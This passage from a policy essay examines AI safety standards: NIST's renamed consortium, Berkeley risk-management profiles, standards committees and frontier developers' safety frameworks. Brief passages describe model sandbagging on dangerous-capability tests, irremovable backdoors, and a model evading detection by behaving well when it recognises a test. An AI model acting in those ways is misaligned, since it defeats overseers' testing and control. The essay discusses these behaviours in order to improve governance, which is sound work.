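NIST's stated purpose for the consortium changed between its two official notices. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) presented the consortium as part of an effort "to create safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence". NIST (2026) instead described a new science of measurement that would "promote the development and use of AI", citing a January 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. NIST's page for applicants also mentions the adoption of "super intelligence technologies", which many safety researchers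 would like to delay.

The renamed consortium has six task groups.

| Task group | Planned work | Likely use for catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Testing zero draft | A preliminary standard on testing whether a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use | Indirect, unless the group also covers dangerous uses that the developer did not intend |
| Annotation for AI risks and validity | Tools for a NIST programme that assesses the risks and effects of AI | Possible, depending on which risks NIST selects |
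| Evaluation and measurement methods | A list of the main gaps and open questions in AI evaluation | Good, because weak tests make dangerous capabilities hard to find |
| BENGAL | Work with IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, on false information, leaks, bad reasoning and attacks on language models | Some, mainly for security |
| Documentation cards | Templates for describing data, models, systems and tests | Indirect, since outsiders need such information to check a developer's claims |
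| Chemical and biological security | Sharing methods for measuring and evaluating these risks | Direct |

NIST called the last of these a restart, so the earlier group had evidently stopped. None of the six groups has a stated task that covers managing the misuse of frontier models, the subject of AI 800-1, or loss of human control, although the evaluation group could take up tests for loss of control. NIST expected the consortium's activities to resume "in earnest" in August 2026.

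Existing members did not have to reapply, but NIST required them to sign an amendment to their agreements. The amendment limits their public comments about the consortium to a fixed statement of its new purpose, with a disclaimer that NIST does not endorse any product. NIST warns that it will take "appropriate action" against members who go beyond that statement. Members may repost NIST's announcements, but they must send NIST the text of any outside piece, such as an opinion article, for clearance before publishing it.

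The scope of the clearance rule is unclear. NIST states it in answer to a question about external pieces in general, but the surrounding questions concern publicity about the consortium. If the rule covers only such publicity, METR could still publish a critical evaluation of a frontier model without clearance. On either reading, a member that thought its task group had ignored a serious risk would find it difficult to say so in public, and such criticism is one of the few ways a small nonprofit can apply pressure.

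### Who stayed and who left

The membership list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026 still includes all seven safety nonprofits from the founding list, as well as RAND, CSET, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has since joined.

The list has about 190 names, roughly a third fewer than the consortium once had. SecureBio, Stanford, Princeton, the Institute for Progress and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops open models, were founding members but are no longer listed. OWASP, the software security nonprofit that became a liaison in Europe, is also missing. NIST does not explain the absences. An organisation may have objected to the new mission, lost interest, or failed to return the amendment. A university may also have had trouble accepting NIST's limits on public statements, though no missing organisation is known to have given that reason.

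The new list includes other safety groups that were not on the founding one: the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society and the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER). It also adds the University of California, Berkeley. Some of these members may have joined the original consortium after its launch, since its membership grew by dozens.

The safety groups therefore make up a slightly larger share of a smaller consortium. This is weak evidence of influence, because existing members only had to sign the amendment to stay, and a group that expected to achieve very little might still have signed to hear what NIST was planning. The list does show that the new mission did not drive out safety nonprofits as a group.

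### Zero drafts

NIST's zero drafts are its most direct link to the formal standards system. A zero draft is a preliminary standard that NIST develops with outside contributors, makes as thorough as possible, and then submits to a private standards body. The first of the six task groups is working on a zero draft about testing AI systems.

If an American delegation took a complete NIST draft on testing to SC 42, it would have the same advantage Singapore had with its worked-out proposal. Safety researchers who had persuaded NIST to include a test for dangerous capabilities would have their wording in front of the committee from the start.

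Contributors to a NIST zero draft would still have to defend their text after a standards body accepts the project, because the body's own experts can rewrite or delete anything and NIST has no special power to stop them. A nonprofit that contributed to the draft but has no seat on the committee would have to rely on others to argue for its passages. Companies that take part in both stages would have a second chance to remove what they disliked.

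NIST describes the testing draft as a way to determine whether a system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use. A chatbot could pass such a test for answering chemistry questions and still give useful advice to someone planning a poisoning. To address this, the draft would have to include testing whether a system lacks certain abilities or prevents users from reaching them. The chemical and biological group will discuss how to do that, but NIST has asked only the testing group to produce a zero draft.

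The task group on documentation has a subject that may be easier to agree on, because people can standardize how tests are described without settling what result would be too dangerous. Standard templates would let one evaluator see what another had done, including how much effort went into finding a model's weaknesses. Safety researchers have long wanted this information from developers.

### Standards for AI agents

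CAISI has also begun work on AI agents, which take actions on a user's behalf as well as answering questions. In January 2026 it asked the public for information on how to secure them. In February it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which aims to make agents secure and able to work with one another. The initiative relies on industry to lead in writing the standards.

This partly takes up a subject that the GovAI researchers raised in 2024. They wanted developers to track an agent's effects on its surroundings, because its written output might not reveal misuse. They also suggested that agents identify themselves to the websites and other services they use. Identification now has a commercial use, since a bank or shop will want to know whose agent is placing an order. It would also help investigators trace an agent that had caused harm, so companies and safety researchers both have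 reason to support it.

Monitoring is less certain to attract such support, because a company that runs agents for its customers would pay for it, while many of the benefits would go to people other than the company and its customers. In Cihon's terms, agent identification would be a network standard, and monitoring for rare and serious misuse would be an enforced one.

### How much influence survived

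NIST says that much of the consortium's earlier work will continue, and its FAQs still list security among the subjects. The claim of continuity has some merit. METR and Apollo Research specialise in testing, and a better way of finding out what a model can do is useful whether the agency calls the purpose safety or innovation. The chemical and biological group is the best example of continuity, because it explicitly addresses a catastrophic risk and has resumed under an administration that dislikes the word "safety".

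FedScoop gives more weight to the changes, treating the consortium's new name and scope as part of a continuing move away from safety. It also notes how little the public has learned about the group's work since 2024. NIST's silence makes this view hard to refute, because NIST would have had good reason to announce a good method for detecting dangerous capabilities if the members had produced one.

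The two accounts mostly describe different kinds of work. The measurement work has continued, and safety researchers can still contribute to it. AI 800-1 was the main American attempt to guide developers on what to do about a worrying measurement, but NIST did not finish it or give the job to any of the new task groups. Safety researchers can therefore still help NIST decide how to test whether a model would assist someone making a biological weapon, but they have no comparable way to argue that a developer should delay the release of a model that would.

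The documents may outlast the institution. The second draft's methods for testing biological and cyber risks remain public, and national delegations and developers can use them. The international network's best practice document already builds on NIST guidance. Safety researchers could submit the same material to a standards committee themselves, but they would then need a seat, time and allies, which the American route had seemed to make unnecessary.

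## Risk-management profiles written outside the standards bodies

Researchers without a seat on a standards committee can still write guidance that official standards lack. They usually start with an official framework worded generally enough to fit any AI system, keep its structure, add specific practices for catastrophic risk, and publish the result as a profile. An official body may then copy some of the additions into its next edition, or companies may adopt them because they already use the framework. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, has worked this way since 2021.

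NIST's *AI RMF 2nd Draft* (2022) describes profiles for particular uses, such as hiring, and "target" profiles, which set out the results an organisation wants from its risk management. NIST prescribed no template and invited others to contribute profiles. A reviewer from Avanade, a technology consultancy, doubted in a margin note that profiles would help much, because organisations' needs and goals differ so widely. This objection is weaker for frontier AI, where a few companies build similar models and face similar dangers.

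### The frameworks that outsiders adapt

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and its *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies and assigns responsibilities. Under Map, it works out what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could affect. Measure covers testing and tracking the risks, and Manage covers the response, including the decision whether to go ahead with the system. NIST expects most organisations to start with Map after setting up Govern.

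Each function contains numbered subcategories, many of them only a sentence long. The full text of Map 1.5 is "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." A company that documents a very high tolerance meets this as fully as a cautious one does. NIST's online companion, the Playbook, lists suggested actions for each subcategory. One suggestion for Map 1.5 is to identify a maximum level of risk above which the organisation will not deploy the system. NIST says readers can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

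ISO/IEC 23894, the international counterpart, applies ISO's general risk-management guidance, ISO 31000, to AI. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) describes both texts as generic. Both are meant for every kind of AI, and guidance that has to suit a bank's credit model as well as a frontier chatbot cannot go into much detail about how a chatbot might help someone make a weapon.

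### What the Berkeley group asked NIST to change

The group first wrote to NIST in September 2021, when the agency was still asking what a framework should contain. The response covered risks to democracy, security and human rights as well as global catastrophes, according to *NIST's AI risk management framework should address key societal-scale risks*, from the University of California research institute CITRIS. The group commented on three versions of the framework in 2022. That year Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks, Jessica Newman and Brandie Nonnecke wrote a 56-page paper with guidance on catastrophic risk and a roadmap of subjects for later editions. Barrett is the "Tony Barrett" whom Cihon mentioned in 2022 as working with NIST.

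Much of UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) consists of small edits, with the passage to change and the new wording. The Berkeley group also asked NIST to keep its statement that development and deployment should stop in some of the highest-risk cases, including where "catastrophic risks are present". As a precedent, the group cited NIST's own cybersecurity guidance, which leads through two cross-references to a rating scale that includes a "catastrophic adverse effect". This was a sensible argument because NIST had already used the word in an official document, so it could hardly reject it as too alarming.

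The table compares five of the group's requests with the final framework.

| Subject | Second draft, 2022 | Berkeley's request | Final framework, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to stop work | In some cases of the highest risk, until risks are "sufficiently mitigated" | Keep the passage | In cases of "unacceptable negative risk levels", until risks are "sufficiently managed" |
| What a system is for (Map 1.1) | Its "intended purpose" | Use the plural; add other beneficial uses and possible misuse | "Intended purposes, potentially beneficial uses"; no mention of misuse |
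| Which risks to measure (Measure 1.1) | The most significant | All identified risks | Identified risks, starting with the most significant |
| Which risks to respond to (Manage 1.3) | The most significant | All identified risks | Those "deemed high priority" |
| When to show that a system is safe (Measure 2.5, later 2.6) | "Deployed product" | Product "to be deployed" | System "to be deployed" |

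The last change is the closest match. The draft's wording could have suggested that a company could wait until after release to test for safety. The group thought testing beforehand was more prudent, and the final wording makes this clear.

NIST adopted the commercially attractive half of the request on Map 1.1. Companies should now document other beneficial uses of a system, but the subcategory does not mention misuse. NIST did add a line to the introduction to Map about anticipating risks from uses the developer did not intend, which partly and indirectly covers misuse.

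The refusal on Manage 1.3 matters more for catastrophic risk. A company that considers a disaster extremely unlikely may never rank it as a high priority, and then the framework gives it no reason to plan a response. The compromise on Measure 1.1 is better, because a company that starts with its most significant risks should eventually reach the others.

NIST kept the passage on stopping work, but the new wording gives companies more discretion. Each organisation decides what is unacceptable, and the responses NIST lists under Manage include accepting a risk. But NIST also removed the word "some", so the advice now applies whenever the risk is unacceptable. The language is still unusually direct for a US government document on AI, and safety researchers can quote it to developers.

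As with AI 800-1, other commenters may have prompted these changes. In margin notes, the Avanade reviewer, a consultant, questioned a reference to finding new markets and could not see how "proxy development" was a limitation in an organisation's processes. NIST removed both phrases, so the notes did about as well as the group's letter on small points of wording. Clear edits that require no concession from NIST seem to have a good chance whoever sends them. This is encouraging for a small nonprofit, but it also means that accepted edits are not a sign of special influence.

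### A citation in the Playbook

The group suggested two ways NIST could use the group's 2022 paper in the Playbook. NIST could list the paper as a reference under Map 1.1 and Map 5.1, which the group called a small step. Or it could copy or adapt several pages as guidance, including a list of factors that could lead to catastrophe.

The Map section of NIST's Playbook lists the paper under Map 5.1, which covers the likelihood and size of a system's effects, but not under Map 1.1. The four suggested actions for Map 5.1 are to choose a scale for rating impacts, test the system at key stages, record likely benefits and harms, and set up red teaming. None of them includes the paper's catastrophic-risk factors.

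NIST also did not add a question the group proposed for Map 1.1 about what perverse behaviour a system's objectives might encourage. The group's example was a recommendation algorithm that learns to show people extremist content because this keeps them on the site. The question is closely related to worries about misaligned AI, but any company with a recommendation system could use it.

An official US page now links to a paper with "catastrophic risks" in its title, but a company could carry out all four actions without considering a catastrophe unless someone there followed the link. The group had more success with a smaller request, for a way to download the Playbook as a single file. NIST now offers a download.

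### A profile for general-purpose models

The 2022 roadmap recommended a separate profile for general-purpose AI. The group then wrote one itself, publishing version 1.0 in 2023 and version 1.1 in January 2025. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* calls version 1.1 the first annual update.

Barrett and colleagues wrote mainly for developers of the largest models. They included models that a company uses only internally and models used for research, which the AI Act's definition leaves out. This matters for catastrophic risk because someone could steal or misuse a model before its developer releases it. They also tried to avoid imposing costs on everyone else. They expected companies that build products on somebody else's model to need only some of the guidance, generally not the expensive parts, and makers of small specialised systems to need none of it.

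The Berkeley profile draws on published research, companies' existing practices, comments on drafts and its authors' own judgement. It includes long excerpts from the Playbook that seemed especially useful for large models. Version 1.1 also includes actions from NIST's generative AI profile, so text has moved from NIST to Berkeley as well as from Berkeley to NIST.

The profile lists nine steps as the minimum. One is to go through the other eight whenever a developer decides whether to proceed with a major stage of development or deployment. The developer should also set limits on the risk it will tolerate, look for foreseeable misuse and possible catastrophic effects, attack its own model to find weaknesses, and keep track of important risks that nobody can measure yet. The precautions include independent audits, building larger models in small steps, and releasing a model in stages.

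One step assigns responsibility along the supply chain. A developer should take on a task if it has much better information or abilities for the task than the other companies involved. For example, the company that trained a model may be the only one that knows what the training data contained, so it should not leave a customer who builds an app on the model to assess that data. The NIST subcategory behind this step, Govern 2.1, covers only roles and communication within an organisation.

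Barrett and colleagues found publishing model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) one of the hardest subjects. Publishing weights lets more people study and check a model, but the developer cannot withdraw them once others have downloaded them. The group therefore recommends a staged release first. It suggests that openness about testing and design, or publishing the weights of smaller models, could provide many of the same benefits.

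Working without a committee let the group add new concerns quickly, whereas a standards committee might have spent months on the definitions alone. Version 1.1 has more on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. It also covers the possibility that developers cannot remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Researchers still disagree about how serious some of these problems are.

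### Map 5.1 for a frontier developer

Suppose a company has trained a model that answers virology questions very well. Under Map 5.1, the company should document the "likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact". The official text lists evidence the company can use, such as the system's expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outside the development team.

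These are sensible sources for ordinary harms. A company assessing a hiring tool can look up complaints about earlier ones. But no earlier chatbot has caused an epidemic, so the virology company would find no such incident. It could then rate the likelihood as low and colour the risk green on a red-amber-green scale while still following the official wording.

The Berkeley profile adds the question of whether the model could lead to significant, severe or catastrophic effects. Barrett and colleagues list factors to examine, including help with biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation of people, the same failure in many important places at once, and loss of human understanding or control of a system. The company therefore has to look at what the model can do, even if nobody has misused it yet.

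The UC Berkeley response contained an earlier version of this guidance, including a list of ways harm can build up, drawn partly from the Future of Life Institute. Small harms can accumulate. A risk may also appear only when people use a system in a new way, or when a larger version has abilities that the smaller one lacked. And an event that is unlikely in any single year can become fairly likely over time. If a model has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster each year, the chance over twenty years is about 18%, and a company that looks only at the first year after release would miss most of that risk.

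The other priority steps determine what the company does with its answer, and what it would have to produce if an auditor asked whether it had followed the profile:

- a record of the catastrophic-risk factors it considered, including those it ruled out
- the results of red teaming, with enough detail to judge how hard the testers tried
- a list of important risks that it could not measure, and how it is tracking them
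- its limits on tolerable risk, and its decision to proceed or stop
- the precautions it considered and its reasons for choosing among them
- a public account of the main findings, such as a system card, with the dangerous details reserved for auditors or similar bodies

This file is much more useful than a green square on a chart. An outsider could see, for instance, that the company's red team included no biologists. But the company would still set its own limits and estimate the danger itself, as a provider would under the draft European risk standard. And because the profile is voluntary, nobody can make the company show the file to an auditor.

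### A test on four existing models

Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems* describes how the group tested its guidance on GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, rating how far each model had fulfilled each of the nine priority steps. The group published a further test on newer models alongside version 1.1.

Such a test can reveal whether the steps are concrete enough to grade and where companies' practices fall short. Its design has two limits. The group had taken some of its guidance from what OpenAI, DeepMind and other developers were already doing, so their models were likely to fulfill at least some of it. The people who wrote the guidance also gave the ratings, so an auditor would want to know whether a second team, with only the profile and the same documents, would give the same ones.

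The test was also retrospective, so it cannot show that the profile changed anything. A better test of influence would compare a developer's practices before and after it started using the profile, and check whether the developer had already planned the changes.

### The move to agents

Version 1.1 left AI agents for a future edition. Thirteen months later, in February 2026, the group published a separate profile on them. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes the 67-page document, by Nada Madkour, Newman and four colleagues. They argue that guidance centred on a model is inadequate for a system that makes its own decisions and sets its own intermediate goals.

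This is a fair criticism of the group's own earlier approach, though version 1.1 had partly anticipated it by asking developers to consider which tools a model might later have. For example, an agent might order laboratory supplies from several shops, and each order could look harmless on its own.

CAISI announced its initiative on agent standards in the same month, so the Berkeley group had a complete document while official bodies were still organising their work. Only Newman is an author of both the 2022 paper and the agent profile, so the method no longer depends on the people who began it.

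### Drafts without an official framework

Some researchers write material for standards without organizing it around NIST's subcategories. In 2024, Gipiškis and colleagues at the AI Standards Lab and elsewhere published a large catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI and measures developers can take to address them. Each entry is self-contained and independent of any particular law, so an expert on a European, American or international committee could use one entry without the others.

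Gipiškis and colleagues also addressed copyright, since a drafter who pastes a paragraph from a journal article into a standard may cause trouble for the standards body. They avoided third-party text and released the catalogue under a public domain licence, so committees can copy it freely. This makes the text easier to adopt but harder to trace, because committees do not have to credit the source.

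*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Siméon Campos of SaferAI and colleagues, combines established methods from safety-critical industries with existing AI practices. The framework has four parts: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. The paper also explains how to apply these parts during the different phases of a system's life. The subjects overlap a good deal with NIST's four functions, but a company familiar with nuclear or aviation safety would recognise more of the method here than in NIST's framework.

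The choice of starting text affects the resulting profile. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) draws mainly on ISO/IEC Guide 51, which standards writers use for safety, on the grounds that it is better suited to protecting human life than ISO 31000. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can include winning a contract, whereas Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm. ISO/IEC 23894 follows ISO 31000, so a safety researcher who adapts it has to add much of the concern for the lives of people outside the organisation that Guide 51 already contains.

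*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* is also the most recent outside assessment of this kind of work. It cited Campos and colleagues among the emerging efforts to bring established methods to frontier AI, but found in April 2026 that developers and researchers still made comparatively limited use of such methods. That was more than a year after Campos and colleagues published their framework and almost four years after the Berkeley group's first guidance. The slow uptake is discouraging, although new safety practices in older industries have also taken a long time to spread.

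### Tracing influence beyond NIST

Borrowing is harder to establish in the EU's Code of Practice, whose safety chapter covers the most advanced models, as the Berkeley profile does. A statement published on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes several rounds of drafting with feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and presents the chapter as a possible starting point for global standards. Researchers could influence the chapter by commenting on drafts or by publishing a profile that its drafters might read.

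A shared practice is weak evidence that one text influenced the other. Barrett and colleagues borrowed from companies, received comments from organisations that develop large models, and mapped their guidance to the AI Act. The Code's drafters had to follow the same Act and listened to some of the same kinds of people, so both groups could easily have arrived at red teaming or staged release independently.

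With company safety frameworks, the companies may have influenced the guidance. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, it listed several ways people might misuse the model, and Barrett and colleagues cite this list as one of the examples behind their guidance. If OpenAI publishes a similar list today, it may be continuing its own practice rather than following the guidance.

Outsiders can compare successive NIST drafts, but not those of SC 42 or JTC 21. A reference to a profile alone shows only that somebody knew of the work. An unusual phrase that appears first in a profile and later in an official text would be fairly good evidence of borrowing, and a statement from the drafters would be better.

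### Speed without authority

A small group can write a profile without going through a national body, paying a participation fee or winning a vote, and anyone can read the result for free. The group can also ask for more than a committee would accept. The AI Standards Lab and Berkeley both produced long documents on general-purpose AI while JTC 21 was still drafting standards for high-risk systems.

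Nobody has to accept a profile. Barrett and colleagues call their nine steps the minimum, but that is their own view, and a developer that completes only five faces no penalty. The companies and national bodies that agree on a formal standard at least have some reason to use it. A buyer who wanted to put the Berkeley profile into a contract would first have to persuade the supplier that it was reasonable to follow.

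The profile describes itself as "soft law", which developers have incentives to follow and regulators can draw on when they write binding rules. It also argues that if good practices become normal, developers can compete without neglecting safety. This is true if nearly all developers follow them. The more demanding steps, however, are what Cihon called enforced standards. Companies have little reason to follow these alone, and a profile cannot make competitors adopt them together, even if it describes them in detail.

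The group may soon have another chance to get its wording into an official text, because NIST is revising the AI Risk Management Framework and plans to update the Playbook afterwards. The group could again ask for a response to every identified risk, and this time it can attach a finished profile with more specific guidance. If NIST renumbers the subcategories, as it did between the 2022 draft and the final version, the group will have to rearrange its profiles to match. More seriously, NIST could also change the passage on stopping work when catastrophic risks are present, and safety researchers may have to defend it again.

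## Whether a finished standard changes what frontier developers do

A formal standard has more authority than a profile, but some people who know the system well doubt that standards can influence the few companies training the most capable models. They think standards come too late, cover the wrong systems, copy the best companies' practices instead of improving them, or lock in methods that nobody has shown to work. Several frontier developers now hold certificates for an AI standard or name standards in their safety frameworks, which is some evidence against these doubts.

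### Slow committees and fast models

CEN and CENELEC accepted the Commission's request in May 2023, and the risk management standard reached its enquiry three years later. AI changed a great deal in much less time. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, two days before Germany stopped taking comments on the draft standard.

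The index measures paid work rather than danger, but an agent that can finish a long project alone is also harder to supervise and more useful to a criminal. If a committee had decided in October 2025 that developers must take extra precautions once a model scored 10%, models would have passed that level before the national bodies finished commenting.

International standards are not much faster. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, for which Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people with experience of writing or using AI standards, reports that they take between 18 and 36 months. ISO has quicker procedures, such as putting another organisation's finished text to a vote, but Roberts and Ziosi consider even these slow for AI, and riskier, because companies can more easily control a text that fewer people examine. Wider participation has also caused delays, because new members reopened nearly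 settled questions. This is awkward for safety researchers, who are often the new members.

The best reply is that rules about process go out of date more slowly than rules about particular tests. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a 2014 guide for standards writers, calls for assessing risk both before and after adding safeguards. Eleven years later, only some frontier developers described doing this in their safety frameworks. A clause that named a benchmark and a pass mark might have become useless within months.

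The clauses that last longest also leave the most to the developer's discretion. "Test for dangerous capabilities before release" will still make sense in 2030, but a developer will be able to satisfy it with an easy test. Process rules can go out of date too. Risk management standards usually start from what a product is for, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. A committee could keep the process in a standard and put the tests in a separate document revised every few months, though whoever wrote that document would then have much of the influence.

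### High-risk systems first

The first harmonised standards for the AI Act cover high-risk systems, such as hiring software, but not general-purpose models. The Commission could request more standards, but at the pace of the first request, a second one accepted in January 2027 would not produce a draft for enquiry until early 2030, which may be too late if dangerous systems arrive within a few years.

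The present standards could still influence frontier developers through their customers. A company that builds a hiring tool on another company's language model needs information about that model to manage its own risks, and can ask for it in the contract. In some industries, a few large buyers have pushed their suppliers into certification this way. Roberts and Ziosi expect this to happen less in AI, because a handful of developers sell to customers in every sector and few buyers are important enough to insist.

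A more promising reply is that the methods carry over from one kind of system to another. For example, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* takes its overall sequence of steps from ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, and selects techniques from IEC 31010, a standard on risk assessment. But some techniques may transfer badly. Fault tree analysis works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, which is easier for a pump with known parts than for a model that nobody fully understands. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reported in October 2025 that researchers had done little to find out how well such techniques suit frontier AI.

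A researcher who improves the European risk standard may therefore also help whoever later writes one for frontier models. But this helps only if those writers borrow the text, and they may prefer to start from the companies' own frameworks.

### Leaders and followers

In 2022, Cihon doubted that standards could influence the most advanced developers. Standards mostly take good practice from the leading developers and spread it to everyone else, he wrote, which raises the minimum level of safety. Using them to improve alignment at the leading labs would depart from that pattern, although he did not think it impossible.

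Roberts and Ziosi reach a similar conclusion from their interviews about standards on bias in language models. They argue that ISO and similar bodies should concentrate on "trailing-edge" issues, where practice is fairly settled, and leave "leading-edge" ones to regulatory intermediaries, organisations that work between rule-makers and companies and supply the technical detail. For instance, a formal standard might require a developer to evaluate its model, while an engineering consortium or a government safety institute publishes the current benchmark.

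Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives. One was for newer organisations to replace the traditional bodies, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did for internet standards after ISO's attempts failed. But strict safety rules need outside pressure, unlike internet protocols, which are network standards in Cihon's sense. Governments already rely on ISO standards, and certifiers audit against them. The other alternative was to make the traditional bodies much faster, which Roberts and Ziosi feared would damage the consensus procedure that gives their standards credibility.

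Bias is an unusual test case, and Roberts and Ziosi do not present it as representative. Standards committees are supposed to argue on technical grounds, but fairness depends on values and national law. One interviewee said a standard based on a common American rule for spotting unfair selection would be illegal to apply in the UK. People disagree much less about whether a chatbot should help someone make a biological weapon. Roberts and Ziosi's doubts about value-laden subjects therefore matter less for catastrophic risk, but their points about speed and unsettled methods apply at least as strongly.

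Something like their division of labour now exists. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced the Appia Foundation on 17 June 2026, with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its members. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia's job as turning international standards into practical criteria for assessors. Appia belongs to the Joint Development Foundation, which Cihon suggested in 2022 as a possible home for a standards organisation made up of people worried about alignment. The members named at the launch are mostly large technology and industrial companies, plus a few firms that sell assessment or compliance services, and none is a safety nonprofit. If Appia's criteria determine what an auditor looks for, a researcher who has spent years on the parent standard may find that the important decisions are made elsewhere.

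The argument about leaders and followers assumes that the companies with the best models also have the best safety practices, which may not be true. A developer with one of the most capable models can still manage risk less well than its rivals, and a higher minimum would change what that developer has to do. This also limits Leong's objection that a safe developer must go beyond any standard, since some developers may not yet meet one.

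Good practice can spread among frontier developers without a committee, but the process can go wrong. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. A framework dated 30 June from xAI (2026), the developer of Grok, contains two consecutive sentences on weighing remaining risk that are identical to OpenAI's. Either xAI copied them or both companies used a common source. In them, each company promises to review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI defines such tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but xAI's sections on identifying, analysing and accepting risk define none. A committee would have taken far longer than 33 days to spread the practice, but an auditor working from a standard would at least have asked xAI to define its tiers.

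### Methods that may not work

Engineers usually standardise a method after they have used it for some time. AI developers have not had that time, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found only limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice. A committee that acts now may therefore standardise a poor method, and companies that follow it could then say they had done what experts require.

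OpenAI calls its risk tiers for loss of control exploratory, except for those about AI improving itself. A model reaches the second of the three tiers partly by being able to reliably avoid detection across a variety of evaluation methods. If a standard required developers to show by testing that they had a model under control, the tests would be least trustworthy for a model that had reached this tier, because it could behave well whenever it recognised a test.

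Safety cases, which GovAI's researchers had unsuccessfully asked NIST to recommend, could be standardised too early. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares how AI researchers write these structured arguments with how engineers in nuclear power, aviation and other industries do it. The engineers begin a safety case during design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written theirs at the end, to justify releasing a finished model because tests found no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers consider an aircraft engine safe partly because of the design decisions that made a crash unlikely, and not only because test planes did not crash.

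They also object to AI researchers' suggestion that successful safety-case arguments could become fixed standards. A safety case is supposed to suit one system in one setting and change with it. If developers could copy an approved argument, they might produce what engineers call "paper safety", documents that confirm a decision already made.

This is a strong argument against standardising the content of a safety case, but a much weaker one against standardising the procedure for making it. A committee could require developers to begin the argument before training, connect each claim to its evidence, and have an independent reviewer look for gaps, without approving any particular reason for believing a model is safe. SC 42 could publish such rules as a technical specification, like the one Gealy is editing.

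Developers have to make decisions while the science is unsettled, with or without a formal standard. Like a standards committee, a company can adopt a bad method in its own framework. It can correct the mistake much faster than ISO could, but it can relax a good rule just as fast. A formal standard is therefore better suited to questions where a hasty change is the greater danger, such as who must approve a release, than to the choice of test.

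### What frameworks and standards can learn from each other

In October 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared the safety frameworks of five frontier developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) mainly with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51. The comparison shows where standards have something to offer these developers. The table gives the main differences, though not every framework follows the general pattern.

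| Subject | Safety frameworks | Risk management standards |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A named officer or group; usually no commitment on resources | Top management, with separate oversight and enough resources |
| Finding risks | A short list chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks | A procedure for finding any foreseeable risk, including the limits of current knowledge |
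| Setting limits | Thresholds for capabilities, often without reasons for the choice | Criteria based on the likelihood and severity of harm |
| Analysing risks | Mainly tests of the model, with early signs that trigger deeper testing | Several methods, leading to an estimate of the risk |
| Deciding | Concrete options, such as stopping development or withholding a model | A comparison with the criteria, which the company must record and communicate |
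| Precautions | Measures specific to AI, such as filters against misuse and staged release | A general order of preference, a plan for applying the measures, and a check on what risk remains |
| Incidents and outside testing | Reporting channels and, in some frameworks, tests by third parties | Little or nothing in the general standards |

The largest gap is in how limits are defined. In aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Frontier developers typically define a limit as a capability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a weapon, and rarely estimate how often a model with that capability would lead to a disaster. The thresholds may also be inconsistent. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company's highest level for cyberattacks represents a similar amount of risk to its highest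 level for biological weapons.

Schuett and colleagues had objected to NIST's use of risk thresholds because estimates of such rare events are unreliable. The Oxford memo does not fully answer this objection, but it does not require a precise number. It recommends that a developer explain why it chose a threshold, connect the threshold to likelihood and severity, and say how it dealt with the uncertainty.

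Medical device makers may also reuse the risk analysis of a similar device, but only after checking systematically how the differences between the two could cause harm. Some AI developers similarly compare a new model with earlier ones to decide how much testing it needs. According to the memo, it is unclear whether they check the differences as carefully. Careful checking matters when a small improvement lets a model finish a dangerous task that the previous version always failed near the end.

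The comparison has some limits. For much of it, the team had only the companies' published frameworks, and it acknowledges that companies may do more internally. Several of the 23 authors work on standards and could be expected to see value in them. The team also gave little attention to management system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard that frontier developers have used for certification.

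### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, and big AI companies adopted it fairly quickly. Manfra (2024) announced Google Cloud's certificate on 18 December 2024. Anthropic (2025) announced its own, issued by the auditing firm Schellman, on 13 January 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an entry for Anthropic's certificate dated October 2025. Microsoft's certificate covers Security Copilot and the models the company offers through Azure AI Foundry, including OpenAI's (Enterprise AI World, *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*).

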